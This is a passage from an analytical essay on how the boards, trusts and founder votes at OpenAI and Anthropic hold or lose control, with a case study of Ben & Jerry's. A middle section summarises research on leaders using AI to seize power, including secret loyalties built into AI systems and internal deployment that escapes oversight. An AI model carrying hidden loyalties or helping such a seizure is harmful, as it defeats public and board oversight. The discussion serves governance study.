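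How much outsiders can take back depends on what they gave. A donor usually has no claim on a gift that the charity has already spent. An employee who leaves cannot take back years of work. Legislators can still pass a law, although they may find it harder once the lab is rich and popular. The fourth step is therefore convincing when applied to OpenAI's early donors, but much less so when applied to governments.

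Some people have made parts of this argument about OpenAI in different terms. In Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), experts and former employees opposed a plan they said would "transfer control" of artificial general intelligence from a charity to a for-profit enterprise. Fortune said the plan would let OpenAI buy itself out of its nonprofit's control, and counted more than 30 signatories, including nine former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. OpenAI dropped the plan the following month.

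When OpenAI went ahead with a revised restructuring plan in October 2025, Mowshowitz called it a theft in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*. He objected that the nonprofit had given up "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars it was already entitled to." Fan and Nguyen say OpenAI's earlier structure led to "a management coup", among other troubles.

These are different accusations. Mowshowitz's accusation is largely about money, and a charity can lose a lot of money and still control the company, as OpenAI's did on paper. A rug pull in the full sense also requires someone to end up with power that the original promise denied them.

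### Three ways for insiders to gain control

Managers can capture a board by filling it with allies. A captured board serves the people it is supposed to supervise, or one outside interest, instead of those it owes duties to. A narrow majority can be enough. If five of nine directors side with the chief executive and the board fills its own vacancies by majority vote, the five can replace each of the other four with an ally as they leave, until the whole board sides with the chief executive.

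The OpenAI Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so a captured majority could last indefinitely and would also control appointments to the PBC's board. Most of the directors who fired Sam Altman in 2023 left when he returned, and he later rejoined the board. That might be capture, but the new directors may have agreed with the staff that firing him was a mistake.

Founders can entrench themselves through special votes, even without allies on the board. Anthropic's founder share is an example. Lichtenberg points out that each founder could give away 98% of their stock and still have a say in how the founder share votes. A founder could then keep power without having much to lose if the company did badly.

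The share could also last a long time. A founder loses their place in the founders' joint company by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being fired for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story based on an early copy of the prospectus. The story's description of how many founders must remain includes the words "or their successors". If successors count towards the minimum, the arrangement could continue after the founders have left. Lichtenberg's account of the later, public filing mentions only the founders.

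It is less clear that the public lost anything when Anthropic created the share. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve it, so the investors who stood to lose influence could refuse. The share took votes from those investors, not from the Trust. But a founder bloc with half the votes matters a great deal if anyone tries to use the failsafe.

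A small group that picks its own successors, as Anthropic's trustees do, can also hold too much power even if no one misbehaves. In early October 2026, before the company published its prospectus, loops noted that the agreement governing the Trust was not public and that the trustees did not have to make public filings. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for consequential decisions was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, which Frazier thought might help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

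Even five wise and honest trustees would choose most of the directors of a company whose products may affect billions of people, and those people cannot remove the trustees. This would betray the public's trust only if the trustees used their position for something other than what Anthropic promised. But people can object to it even if the trustees do what was promised, just as they can object to a benevolent monarch they cannot remove.

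### Why AI could make this worse

Leaders usually need many other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. OpenAI's staff could force Altman's return in 2023 because the company needed them. That dependence also restrains a chief executive, who cannot do something most of the staff would quit over.

AI could remove this restraint by taking over the employees' work. To use invented numbers, suppose a lab has 3,000 engineers and needs at least 2,000 to keep its models running and improving. If its leader does something outrageous, the lab can keep going as long as no more than 1,000 leave. If AI systems take over most of the work and 100 engineers are enough, 2,900 can leave without stopping the lab, and the leader can pick 100 loyal engineers in advance.

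In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argued more broadly that a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company, could use AI to seize power. Past coup leaders needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. AI systems could do much of their work, and a developer could make the systems loyal to one person. The three researchers also worried that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people come to rely on, and that a few leaders could keep the most capable systems for their own use.

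Their remedies include rules against using AI in this way and having several parties oversee how a developer uses its own systems. A board could be one of those parties, if it can find out what the company is doing and is willing to confront the chief executive. A captured board would be worse than none, because outsiders might assume that someone was overseeing the company.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examines how the same danger could arise from internal deployment, which means making an AI system available only within the company that developed it. The most valuable use of such a system may be to automate AI research. A company that does this first could pull further ahead of its rivals, and might prefer to keep its best systems to itself. In one of the paper's scenarios, very rapid AI improvement inside a company lets it accumulate power that nobody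 outside detects, until that power disrupts democratic institutions.

They recommend rules on who may use the most advanced systems and for what, and they want companies to share information with government agencies and selected employees. They also propose a dedicated Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, separate from the company's board of directors and supported by a technical team, to supervise decisions about internal use. As with other boards, it would matter who appoints the members, because a chief executive with that power could choose friends.

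Internal deployment is hard for existing boards to oversee. The clearest power of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is to halt a release, which doesn't help when a lab uses a system only internally. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's remit also covers safety practices in model development, so it could investigate an unreleased system, but it would have to know that the system existed and that someone was misusing it.

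AI would affect all three ways of gaining control. If managers had captured the board, fewer employees would be able to warn anyone. Founders with special votes would have less need to keep staff and investors happy. A small board's decisions would reach further into other people's lives.

AI already writes most of the code at the leading labs. In 2024 it wrote just over a quarter of new code at Google, according to the figure Stix and colleagues cite. Labs still need their employees, however. They compete hard for senior researchers, and a mass resignation would hurt. The argument is stronger as a warning about rules that will remain in force for years. Special votes that may be tolerable while employees can revolt could become dangerous once they cannot, and no known term of Anthropic's founder share depends on how many people the company still needs.

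### Musk's bid for OpenAI

In February 2025 a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. The board rejected the offer within days. Nolan (2025) explains in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that the directors had no duty to take the best price. They answered to OpenAI's charter and mission, which made it easier to refuse a bid they thought would not help the mission. Twitter's directors had much less room to refuse Musk's offer for that company.

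The board had good reasons to refuse Musk's offer. He ran a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI. One of the main purposes of a mission board is also to be able to turn down a rich buyer, and a charity that sold its most important asset to the highest bidder would be a poor guardian of its mission.

But the same freedom protects the people already in charge. OpenAI was then planning to turn its business into a PBC that would run its operations, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in fields such as health care and education. The company had to decide what the nonprofit should receive in return, and Nolan says that Altman had reportedly suggested about $49 billion, around half of Musk's offer. An ordinary seller would have used the higher bid to get a better price, but OpenAI's directors could reject it and keep negotiating with their own chief executive.

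Nolan also reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit board, which could help it fend off hostile takeovers and overrule other investors. The plan may have been a sincere attempt to keep OpenAI committed to its mission, and it would have answered critics who said the company was abandoning its purpose. But it would also have made the sitting directors harder to remove, and nobody could tell from the voting rights alone whether they would be used to protect the mission or to keep the directors in power.

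Economists often defend hostile takeovers because the threat of one disciplines bad managers. A board that is immune to takeovers escapes the pressure to drift that Hart and Zingales described, but it also loses that discipline. Someone else then has to remove self-serving directors. At OpenAI, that is mostly the Foundation's own board and, in serious cases, the attorneys general.

### The case for founder control

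Founders can protect a mission because markets cannot easily replace them. Anthropic says in its filing that its seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and warns investors that its structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests over any length of time. The seven founders, who left OpenAI over safety, are all still at Anthropic. The three directors would probably care more about the share price if investors chose them.

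Anthropic can also point to revenue it has given up. According to Ya Libnan, it restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model with particularly strong cybersecurity abilities, and chose not to develop image and video generators so it could spend its computing power on research and safety. The Mythos Preview restriction is better evidence that Anthropic will sacrifice revenue, because a company may also skip a product line for ordinary business reasons. But both decisions came before the founders had their special votes, so while they are some evidence of the founders' priorities, they are little help in judging whether the votes were necessary.

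The founders' history with the Trust also counts in their favor. People planning to take back control later would be unlikely to create a body that could elect most of the board and let its power grow on schedule. Anthropic's outside counsel, who drafted the Trust, attributed it to the founders' "deep commitment" to social good in a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Praise from the company's lawyers is weak evidence, but the Trust did receive its right to elect a majority in February 2026. Reports of the plan for special founder votes followed that September.

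Extra votes let a founder block pressure from investors, whether the investors want more profit or fewer harms. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through such votes. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company pushed back. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. In this case the outside shareholders were closer to the public interest than the founder was.

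Unlike Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders have to agree among themselves. Ya Libnan describes their arrangement as spreading power beyond Dario Amodei to a group of close-knit executives. The seven founders, two of whom are brother and sister, have worked together for years. They may restrain one another, or they may share the same blind spots and be reluctant to vote against one another.

On balance, founder control protects reasonably well against investors but poorly against the founders themselves, because it depends on their keeping their original values under much greater temptation. After the founders are gone, the board will move to staggered terms, which will preserve some insulation from investors. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly given up staggered terms this century, which has made them more responsive to shareholders.

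### Changed terms and divided powers

A company may change its terms because its circumstances have changed, as OpenAI's did when donations fell short of its costs. OpenAI's lawyers, explaining its later plans to California's attorney general, said many potential investors had declined because of its unusual structure, according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. If that is true, the directors had to choose between keeping the old terms and raising enough money to stay at the frontier.

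Obsolete notes that the lawyers' claim conflicts with a Bloomberg report that investors had wanted to buy more than OpenAI was selling in its October 2024 funding round. Some investors may have stayed away while others competed to get in. SoftBank pressed for the restructuring by reserving the right to take back $10 billion of a $30 billion investment if it failed. Such pressure is consistent with ordinary drift. *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, the Harvard Law Review publication with the chapter on amoral drift, suggests that OpenAI may already have drifted substantially by the time its investors and staff brought Altman back.

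The lack of a plan makes the founders less to blame, but a donor who paid for a charity and got a stake in a large technology company has the same complaint either way. Intent does matter for prevention, because vetting founders might stop a planned fraud, while only rules that hold up under financial pressure will stop unplanned drift.

Defenders also say that divided powers make a takeover difficult. In May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to remove the company from nonprofit control after talks with two attorneys general (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, the chief executive, had a largely new board, eager investors and a loyal staff, but Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said that the reversal left him "only partway toward his goal".

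This is good evidence that outside powers can stop a change, but weaker evidence that the board can, because the board had supported the original plan. At Anthropic, changing the structure takes substantial agreement from several parties, according to Stokel-Walker. This protection depends on how independent those parties are. If founders, employees and large investors all stand to gain from the same change, their separate votes will do little to prevent it.

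### How to tell a rug pull from drift

Drift and a rug pull can both end with a dangerous product on sale and a neglected mission, but they should differ in who gains control. When a company drifts, its leaders yield influence over decisions to investors, customers and indispensable staff. In a rug pull, a few insiders become harder to remove than the original promise allowed.

By that test, OpenAI's 2025 restructuring looks more like drift. Investors received uncapped returns, while the Foundation kept the formal power to choose the company's directors. Not For Private Gain calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public" but says the nonprofit kept its critical responsibility for safety. Anthropic's founder share changed control more than money, which is closer to a rug pull. But Anthropic has largely kept the promise at issue, which was that the Trust would choose most of the directors.

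The strongest evidence that insiders were seeking control would come from a decision in which keeping their power conflicted with both profit and the mission. Suppose Anthropic's trustees wanted to replace the chief executive with someone who had a better record on safety and whom investors also preferred. Founders who had come to put profit first would have no reason to object. If the founders still used their votes to weaken the Trust, that would be hard to explain except as an attempt to keep control.

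OpenAI may provide an easier test. An expert quoted by Fortune in June 2026 said that if OpenAI's structure makes it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation, it would not be surprising for the company to ask the attorneys general to modify the restructuring agreements. A request to loosen the rule that directors must ignore profit in safety decisions would suggest drift, because it would mainly benefit investors. If OpenAI instead asked to limit the Foundation's power to remove directors, without investors having demanded it, there would be much stronger reason to suspect a rug pull.

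## The case that boards still represent public and stakeholder interests

Defenders of mission boards argue that a board answering to no single group will usually treat everyone else better than a founder or a set of investors would, though few of them think such boards are strong or incorruptible. The theory behind this argument is older than the AI labs and was written about ordinary public companies.

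### The board as a neutral arbiter

In *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law*, Blair and Stout (1999) argued that a board exists to protect everyone who commits something to a company that they cannot easily take back. For example, an engineer, a chip supplier and an investor might build an AI model together. The engineer spends years learning systems that no other company uses, and the supplier builds equipment to the lab's specifications. Once the model earns money, nobody can say how much of that money each of them produced.

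They could agree in advance to split the revenue equally, but then each would have a reason to slack off. If extra work by the engineer would bring in $90,000, the engineer would get only $30,000 of it, and would not do the work if it took $40,000 to make the effort worthwhile. They could settle the shares afterwards, but then they would waste time and money fighting over them. And research is too unpredictable for any contract to cover everything that might happen.

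Blair and Stout's solution is for all three to give up control to a board. The corporation owns what they make together, and the board decides who does what and who gets what. They cite the economist Steven Cheung's account of laborers in China who pulled boats upriver in teams and jointly hired someone to whip anyone who slowed down. Founders give up control too. Steve Jobs co-founded Apple in 1976, and by 1985 its board had stripped him of day-to-day responsibilities. A founder accepts that risk because other people would commit less to a company that the founder could run at their expense.

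Even self-interested directors try to keep every important group satisfied enough to stay, because they want to keep their jobs. A board can also be useful without being especially competent. Blair and Stout suppose that a lazy board wastes half of what the team gains by working together. The team members may still prefer that board to control by one of them, if the others would then contribute so little that there would be almost nothing to share.

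Blair and Stout wanted neither shareholders nor stakeholders (the people a company affects, such as workers, customers and neighbors) to control directors directly. Their view differs from the usual progressive proposal to let employees or other stakeholders elect or sue directors. Shareholders have gained a good deal of power since 1999, but *Team Production Revisited*, a later article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, finds that Blair and Stout's theory still describes American companies well.

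### How well the theory fits a lab

If the theory is right, a lab with an independent board should find it easier to attract people who must commit years of work. Former employees' claim that nonprofit control helped OpenAI recruit partly supports this. OpenAI's lawyers cited that claim in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. The lawyers also reported that the structure deterred some investors, which fits the theory too, because the board owed investors nothing and so was not neutral between them and the rest of the team.

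The theory also explains why OpenAI's board gave way in 2023. An arbiter's first task is to keep the team together, and nearly the whole staff was threatening to leave. This makes the theory awkward to use in defense of mission boards, because it implies that directors will look after the people who can leave, and the public cannot. Blair and Stout would count creditors or a local community as part of the team if they had invested in the company's success, but a stranger whom a dangerous model might harm has no investment in the lab to withdraw.

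Blair and Stout also exclude nominally public companies that one shareholder or group controls, which would rule out Meta. Anthropic is harder to place because its founders dominate the general vote, but the Trust can elect most of the board. The Trust supplies neither money nor labor and takes no profit, so it is closer to a neutral arbiter than most controlling shareholders are. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it supervises, so it has a stake in any dispute over money, even though it must spend its share on charity.

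### What the labs say their designs are for

Anthropic argued in 2023 that customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over terms, but the general public, which is also affected by the company's externalities, cannot. It therefore tried to weaken the control of stockholders, who can normally sue directors and vote them out.

PBC status mainly protects directors from shareholder lawsuits. Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that shareholders would find it harder to sue the board for putting safety ahead of profit. He said the board might have to choose between releasing a model sooner, which would give the company more time with the best model on the market, and testing it longer, which would make its safety researchers more confident in it. PBC status makes it legally safer for directors to choose more testing, although the business judgment rule already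 protected them fairly well. It matters most when directors want to say openly that they are giving up profit for the public's benefit.

Anthropic called the Trust "a different kind of stockholder", one that elects directors but does not gain when the share price rises. In a 2026 announcement of a new trustee, the company said the Trust provides a check on how it develops and deploys AI. Time concluded that the Trust's directors would face much the same incentives as the other directors, because they owe the same duties. One reply in online debates about the Trust was that directors with the same legal duties can have different incentives. For example, a director who owns little stock and depends on the trustees for reappointment has different reasons to act than a founder with a fortune in shares. That seems right, but it depends on how much stock the Trust's directors own.

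Anthropic intended the Trust for extreme events, not for ordinary business, where it thought safety and profit mostly went together. For example, the Trust could make sure that the company's leaders had reason to test a model for catastrophic risks, or to secure it against theft by a foreign state, before trying to be first to market. Anthropic also let the Trust's powers grow slowly, because it thought a young company works best with simple governance and affects outsiders more as it matures. Anthropic called the design an experiment and said it was not ready to recommend the design to others.

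In a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who designed the Trust described a close working relationship between the trustees and the company. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before appointing a new trustee. In return, they can request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse some requests, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. The trustees therefore have better access to information than most shareholders, but they have to know what to ask for.

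OpenAI's defense of its nonprofit relies more on what its competitors are like. When a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, OpenAI's lawyers answered that the nonprofit would keep control, including the right to refuse a sale of the company or a change to its mission. They compared this arrangement to Mozilla's, in which a nonprofit foundation controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

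The lawyers also argued that OpenAI's mission required it to raise more money. Google planned to spend $75 billion on AI that year and Meta as much as $65 billion. If OpenAI fell behind, they wrote, a few people and companies without a charitable mission might control artificial general intelligence. The letter is advocacy, and its argument would justify almost any concession to investors that left the nonprofit nominally in charge. But the argument does not depend on PBC status, since the lawyers noted that xAI was then a PBC too and still counted it among the companies without a charitable mission.

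### Power that nobody sees in use

The power of trustees or foundation directors to dismiss people can matter even if they never use it. In Blair and Stout's account, a board rarely needs to fire an executive for taking an enormous salary while profits fall, because the executive knows that it could. People lower in the company likewise settle their own disputes to avoid sending them up to directors who may be badly informed and whose decision nobody can predict. *Boards of Directors as Mediating Hierarchs*, which returns to the theory, adds that a board's final say probably prevents many disputes from arising.

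At a lab, for example, managers might drop a risky release plan before any director hears of it, or choose a cautious head of safety because they expect the trustees to ask about the appointment. Outsiders would see a board that never objected, but they would see the same thing if managers had stopped taking the board seriously. The argument therefore requires some evidence that the threat of board intervention is credible, and Altman's return in 2023 probably made it less credible at OpenAI.

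Online debates about the Trust show a similar disagreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argued that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Other critics said the trustees were slow to fill board seats and chose directors who seemed unlikely to provide serious oversight.

Some of the people who replied had served on boards or prepared material for them, and they thought the critics misunderstood how boards work:

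- A few months is a reasonable time to spend finding a good director. The best candidate may first have to sell shares in a competitor, or wait out a restriction that follows a government job.
- A board can keep a list of people it could appoint in an emergency, so an empty seat does not show that it is unprepared.
- Legal and political limits on a power do not make it worthless. An American president can still influence legislation with a veto that Congress might override.

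These are good answers to the charge that the Trust is powerless, but they are weaker as a defense of its actual conduct. Patience carries little risk when a board has a comfortable majority, but in 2026 a single vacancy was enough to end the majority held by the Trust's directors. One critic accepted that the Trust was behaving as such bodies normally do, but objected that normal boards do far too little to govern a technology this dangerous. Experience on a hospital or charity board is useful for judging whether a delay is odd, but less useful for judging how closely someone should watch a company that is trying to build AI more capable than people.

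### Compared with an ordinary company

Much of the defenders' case is that mission boards are better than the alternative. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably look like Meta or SpaceX, where no director has a public duty. Even a weak trustee can raise questions about the public interest, which is nobody's job at Meta or SpaceX.

In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) thought the labs deserved praise for limiting their own pursuit of profit before they even had products, when other technology companies had resisted limits of any kind. But he thought the effort might be failing. At OpenAI, the chief executive appointed the internal group that assessed dangerous models, and the board relied on that group to know when to overrule the chief executive.

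Caputo suggested borrowing from agencies such as the Federal Reserve, whose leaders serve staggered 14-year terms and can be removed by the president only for cause. A lab's board could approve appointments to its safety teams, protect their members from dismissal, and pay them from a fund that did not depend on the company's growth. This would make part-time directors less dependent on managers for information. Caputo still thought democratic oversight would serve humanity better.

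The comparison with Meta is fair for deciding how to organize a lab that will exist anyway. It is less clearly fair if the structure helped the lab grow. Some of the engineers who joined OpenAI because a charity controlled it might otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI, leaving OpenAI smaller and the race perhaps slower. The comparison also leaves out regulation. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to fire Altman in 2023, wrote in an article quoted by Time that they applauded companies' sincere efforts, but that self-regulation would be unenforceable under strong profit incentives. They wanted governments to take an active role.

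### What happened when other companies made promises

In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Harvard legal scholars Bebchuk and Tallarita (2021) argued that relying on corporate leaders to protect stakeholders is inadequate and does substantial harm. Leaders' pay and careers depend mostly on shareholders, so leaders have little reason to help anyone else when it costs shareholders money.

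In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, issued a statement committing its 181 signatories to deliver value to all their stakeholders. Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, collected more than 600 documents from the 128 American public companies that had signed, covering the two years after the statement. They reasoned that if the promise was sincere, the companies should have changed their own rules.

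- Of the 128 companies, 105 updated their governance guidelines, which describe what the board is for. Only nine changed the wording about the company's purpose, and 57 kept wording that put shareholders first. Apple updated its guidelines on the statement's first anniversary and kept a sentence about serving shareholders' long-term interests.
- Shareholders at 26 of the companies submitted 42 proposals about carrying out the statement. The companies opposed every one. Seventeen of them said they already followed its principles.
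- Only one company's bylaws made any relevant mention of stakeholders.
- Many companies required directors to own stock or take it as pay. None of the guidelines tied directors' pay to how stakeholders fared.

Some of the proposals asked companies to become PBCs. JPMorgan Chase, whose chief executive had chaired the Business Roundtable when it issued the statement, replied that directors of an ordinary corporation could already consider stakeholders, as long as this did not conflict with shareholders' interests. Bank of America said there was no precedent for a PBC of its size and complexity. That objection is now out of date, since Anthropic was about to become the most valuable company with PBC status, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

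The study examines company documents, not how companies treated people. A company that had always treated its workers well would also have said that it had nothing to change. But that explanation does not easily account for the replies to shareholders, because these companies had just accepted praise for making a historic change and then told regulators and investors that they had not changed anything.

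Unlike the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic wrote a public benefit into their charters, became PBCs, and gave bodies outside the ordinary shareholder vote the power to choose directors. By Bebchuk and Tallarita's test, that is evidence of a real commitment. Critics who treat the labs' missions as public relations should have to explain why the labs went to so much trouble.

Part of the criticism still applies to the labs. Bebchuk and Tallarita also warned that leaders can use a promise to stakeholders to free themselves from shareholders, and then perform badly or serve themselves. The Business Roundtable companies left their shareholders' votes in place, so an empty promise did little to reduce their accountability. The labs weakened those votes, so if their promise turned out to be empty, their leaders would answer to fewer people than an ordinary chief executive does. The incentives have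 also changed less than the rules. Anthropic's trustees own no shares, but its founders and many of its staff do, and they make most of the decisions.

Bebchuk and Tallarita also warn that such promises discourage governments from passing laws that would protect people properly, a concern close to McDonnell and Rozenshtein's worry about regulators. Anthropic's explanation of the Trust is at least consistent with wanting those laws, since Anthropic describes special governance as a response to laws and norms that had not caught up with AI.

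### Which public the boards represent

The public can't vote out a trustee who ignores it, as it can a member of Congress. The Trust's lawyers compared how trustees choose their successors to how hospital boards do it. But hospitals operate under detailed laws, and they mostly affect people who come to them for treatment.

The trustees therefore represent the public as a guardian represents a child, by deciding what is good for people who have not instructed them. This works best where almost everyone agrees, and much less well where the public is divided. Hardly anyone wants a model that helps terrorists make a weapon, and trustees can know that without an election. But a patient with an incurable disease may want AI research to go as fast as possible, while an office worker who expects to lose a job to it may want it to slow down. A trustee cannot work out which of them to favor from the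 phrase "the long-term benefit of humanity". In October 2026 the Trust added the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Scientific expertise like his helps a trustee judge dangers, but it gives no special standing to choose between the patient and the worker.

In 2025 OpenAI set up a commission of civic leaders, including Dolores Huerta, co-founder of the United Farm Workers union, and asked many nonprofits for their views, including the groups that had petitioned against OpenAI. But the commission was to advise on the charitable work of OpenAI's nonprofit in areas such as health and education. OpenAI's letter gives the commission no role in deciding which models are safe to release.

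Voters have had some indirect influence on OpenAI through the elected attorneys general of California and Delaware. People in the other 48 states and the rest of the world have had no such influence, although OpenAI counted more than 500 million users worldwide in 2025. Daniel Colson, who runs the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit research group, told Time that Anthropic had done a good job on its structure, which he said was better than OpenAI's. He also called such structures "extremely illegitimate" as a way to govern artificial general intelligence and said governments would have to issue binding rules.

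## The case that independent guardians do too much

The public cannot vote out Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors, and investors do not choose them. Many critics expect them to give in to whoever has the money. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, agree that this may happen, but they also warn that people who answer to nobody may act rashly, cost investors a lot of money and set back the cause they are there to protect.

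### Agents without principals

Shareholders can replace an ordinary director who does badly and pay one in stock for doing well. Fried and Reiter call mission guardians "agents without principals" because neither method works for them. A guardian who depended on investors for the job would not be independent of them. Companies report profit every quarter, but nobody can measure a benefit to humanity well enough to pay a bonus for it.

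Guardians with nothing to gain may do too little, but they may also do too much, because investors bear the losses if a bold decision goes wrong.

Fried and Reiter say an arrangement has clearly failed when the guardians both hurt investors and set back the mission as the guardians themselves understood it. Investors' losses alone do not count as failure, because directors who give up profit for the sake of the mission are doing their job. Fried and Reiter call the combined failure "double trouble" and the danger of it "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream company where they think it first happened. Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected with one of the disputes in the paper.

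### The terms of the Ben & Jerry's sale

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote social causes. The share price halved between 1993 and 1999, according to van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, and the fall attracted buyers. Unilever, a consumer goods conglomerate, offered $43.60 a share. A group led by Cohen had offered $38. The board accepted Unilever's offer in April 2000, but only after Unilever agreed to an unusual division of power:

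- Unilever controlled finances and operations, and it chose the chief executive after consulting the board.
- An 11-seat board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in a way that a majority reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand.
- Unilever filled two of the seats. The other nine directors chose their own successors, and nobody could remove one of them unless a majority of the nine asked for it.
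- Unilever gave the Ben & Jerry's Foundation $5 million, and the company was to give at least $1.1 million a year to charity for ten years.

The agreement had no rule for settling disputes over whether a matter belonged to the business or the mission. For two decades the two sides mostly managed without one. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, but Unilever kept it open after the independent directors objected. Relations were worse than they looked, though, and Fried and Reiter report that the directors sometimes considered suing.

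### The decision on sales in Israel

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream in Israel under license since the late 1980s. He also sold it in Israeli-occupied territory, and around 2014 activists began pressing the board to end those sales. Anuradha Mittal, who became chair in 2018, took a growing interest in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling in the occupied territories and would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022.

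The announcement also said that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that sentence against the directors' wishes, and they publicly disowned it. The sentence mattered because Israeli law forbids companies to refuse customers based on location. Fried and Reiter explain that leaving the settlements therefore meant leaving Israel altogether.

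Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. More than 30 American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six told their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger sued, and so did some of Unilever's shareholders. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for pressing companies to change, advised Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, to end the boycott. Peltz joined Unilever's board in July 2022, and two months later Jope announced his retirement.

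The cost of the decision is much harder to establish. Fried and Reiter put the early fall in Unilever's market value at almost $10 billion, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino 2026) puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results at about the same time, and one of the news stories Fried and Reiter cite linked the fall to rising commodity prices. The states' sales, which Gioino puts at almost $1 billion, were less than 1% of a company then worth about $150 billion. The directors certainly harmed Unilever, but nobody has worked out how much of the loss they caused.

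In June 2022, six months before Zinger's license to sell Ben & Jerry's was to expire, Unilever overrode the brand's directors. It settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring the business in Israel and the occupied territories to him, with the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand but not the English one. He could now sell the ice cream indefinitely, and the directors could no longer end the sales they objected to by refusing to renew his license.

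### How the owner regained control

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for humanitarian and human rights groups, and later agreed to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The directors sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and censoring statements about Gaza, which Unilever denied. In 2025 Unilever stopped funding the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, to which it had given about $5 million a year, saying that the foundation's trustees had resisted basic oversight.

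Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as a separate company, The Magnum Ice Cream Company. After that, the directors of Ben & Jerry's could no longer hurt Unilever's shareholders. Magnum changed the subsidiary's bylaws to add a nine-year term limit, which counted years already served and so disqualified Mittal and two other independent directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the owner's two appointees.

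In August 2026 a federal judge dismissed seven of the independent directors' ten claims and part of an eighth, according to *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry’s lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026). The judge held that the merger agreement gave the directors no right to sue on the company's behalf. They could still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue over missed payments.

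Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors, whose experience includes civil rights and environmental justice (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). The company also plans to replace its charitable foundation. Cohen argued that the company had added the directors improperly, but a spokesperson replied that the appointments gave it "the right governance as per the merger agreement" (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*). Cohen had already accused Magnum of destroying the brand by stopping it from criticizing President Trump. Magnum said Ben & Jerry's was still a "bold voice for social justice" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum*).

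People who think mission boards are too weak could cite the same case. The owner sold the Israeli business over the directors' objections, stopped paying their foundation and changed the rules so that they had to leave. Fried and Reiter respond that the legality of the rule change is disputed, and that everyone, including Unilever, treated the directors as unaccountable for more than four years. Both readings are partly right, because the directors were able to start an expensive fight that they lacked the power to win.

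Before the spin-off, Van den Hoek concluded that the independent board had been surprisingly resilient in preserving the mission, and that the founders' real mistake was giving up ownership. The purge of the board counts against the first conclusion but supports the second.

Fried and Reiter also think the directors strayed from their mission. The company's articles call the mission "nonpartisan" and list priorities such as sustainability, philanthropy and food ingredients. But the articles also mention eliminating injustice in "international communities", and the mission statement that van den Hoek quotes includes support for nonviolent ways to achieve peace, so the directors could reasonably have thought that the West Bank fell within their mission. This helps the directors' defense, but it also supports Fried and Reiter's wider point, because such an open-ended mission gives a lot of discretion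 to whoever interprets it. The missions of OpenAI and Anthropic are at least as open-ended.

### Fully and partly insulated guardians

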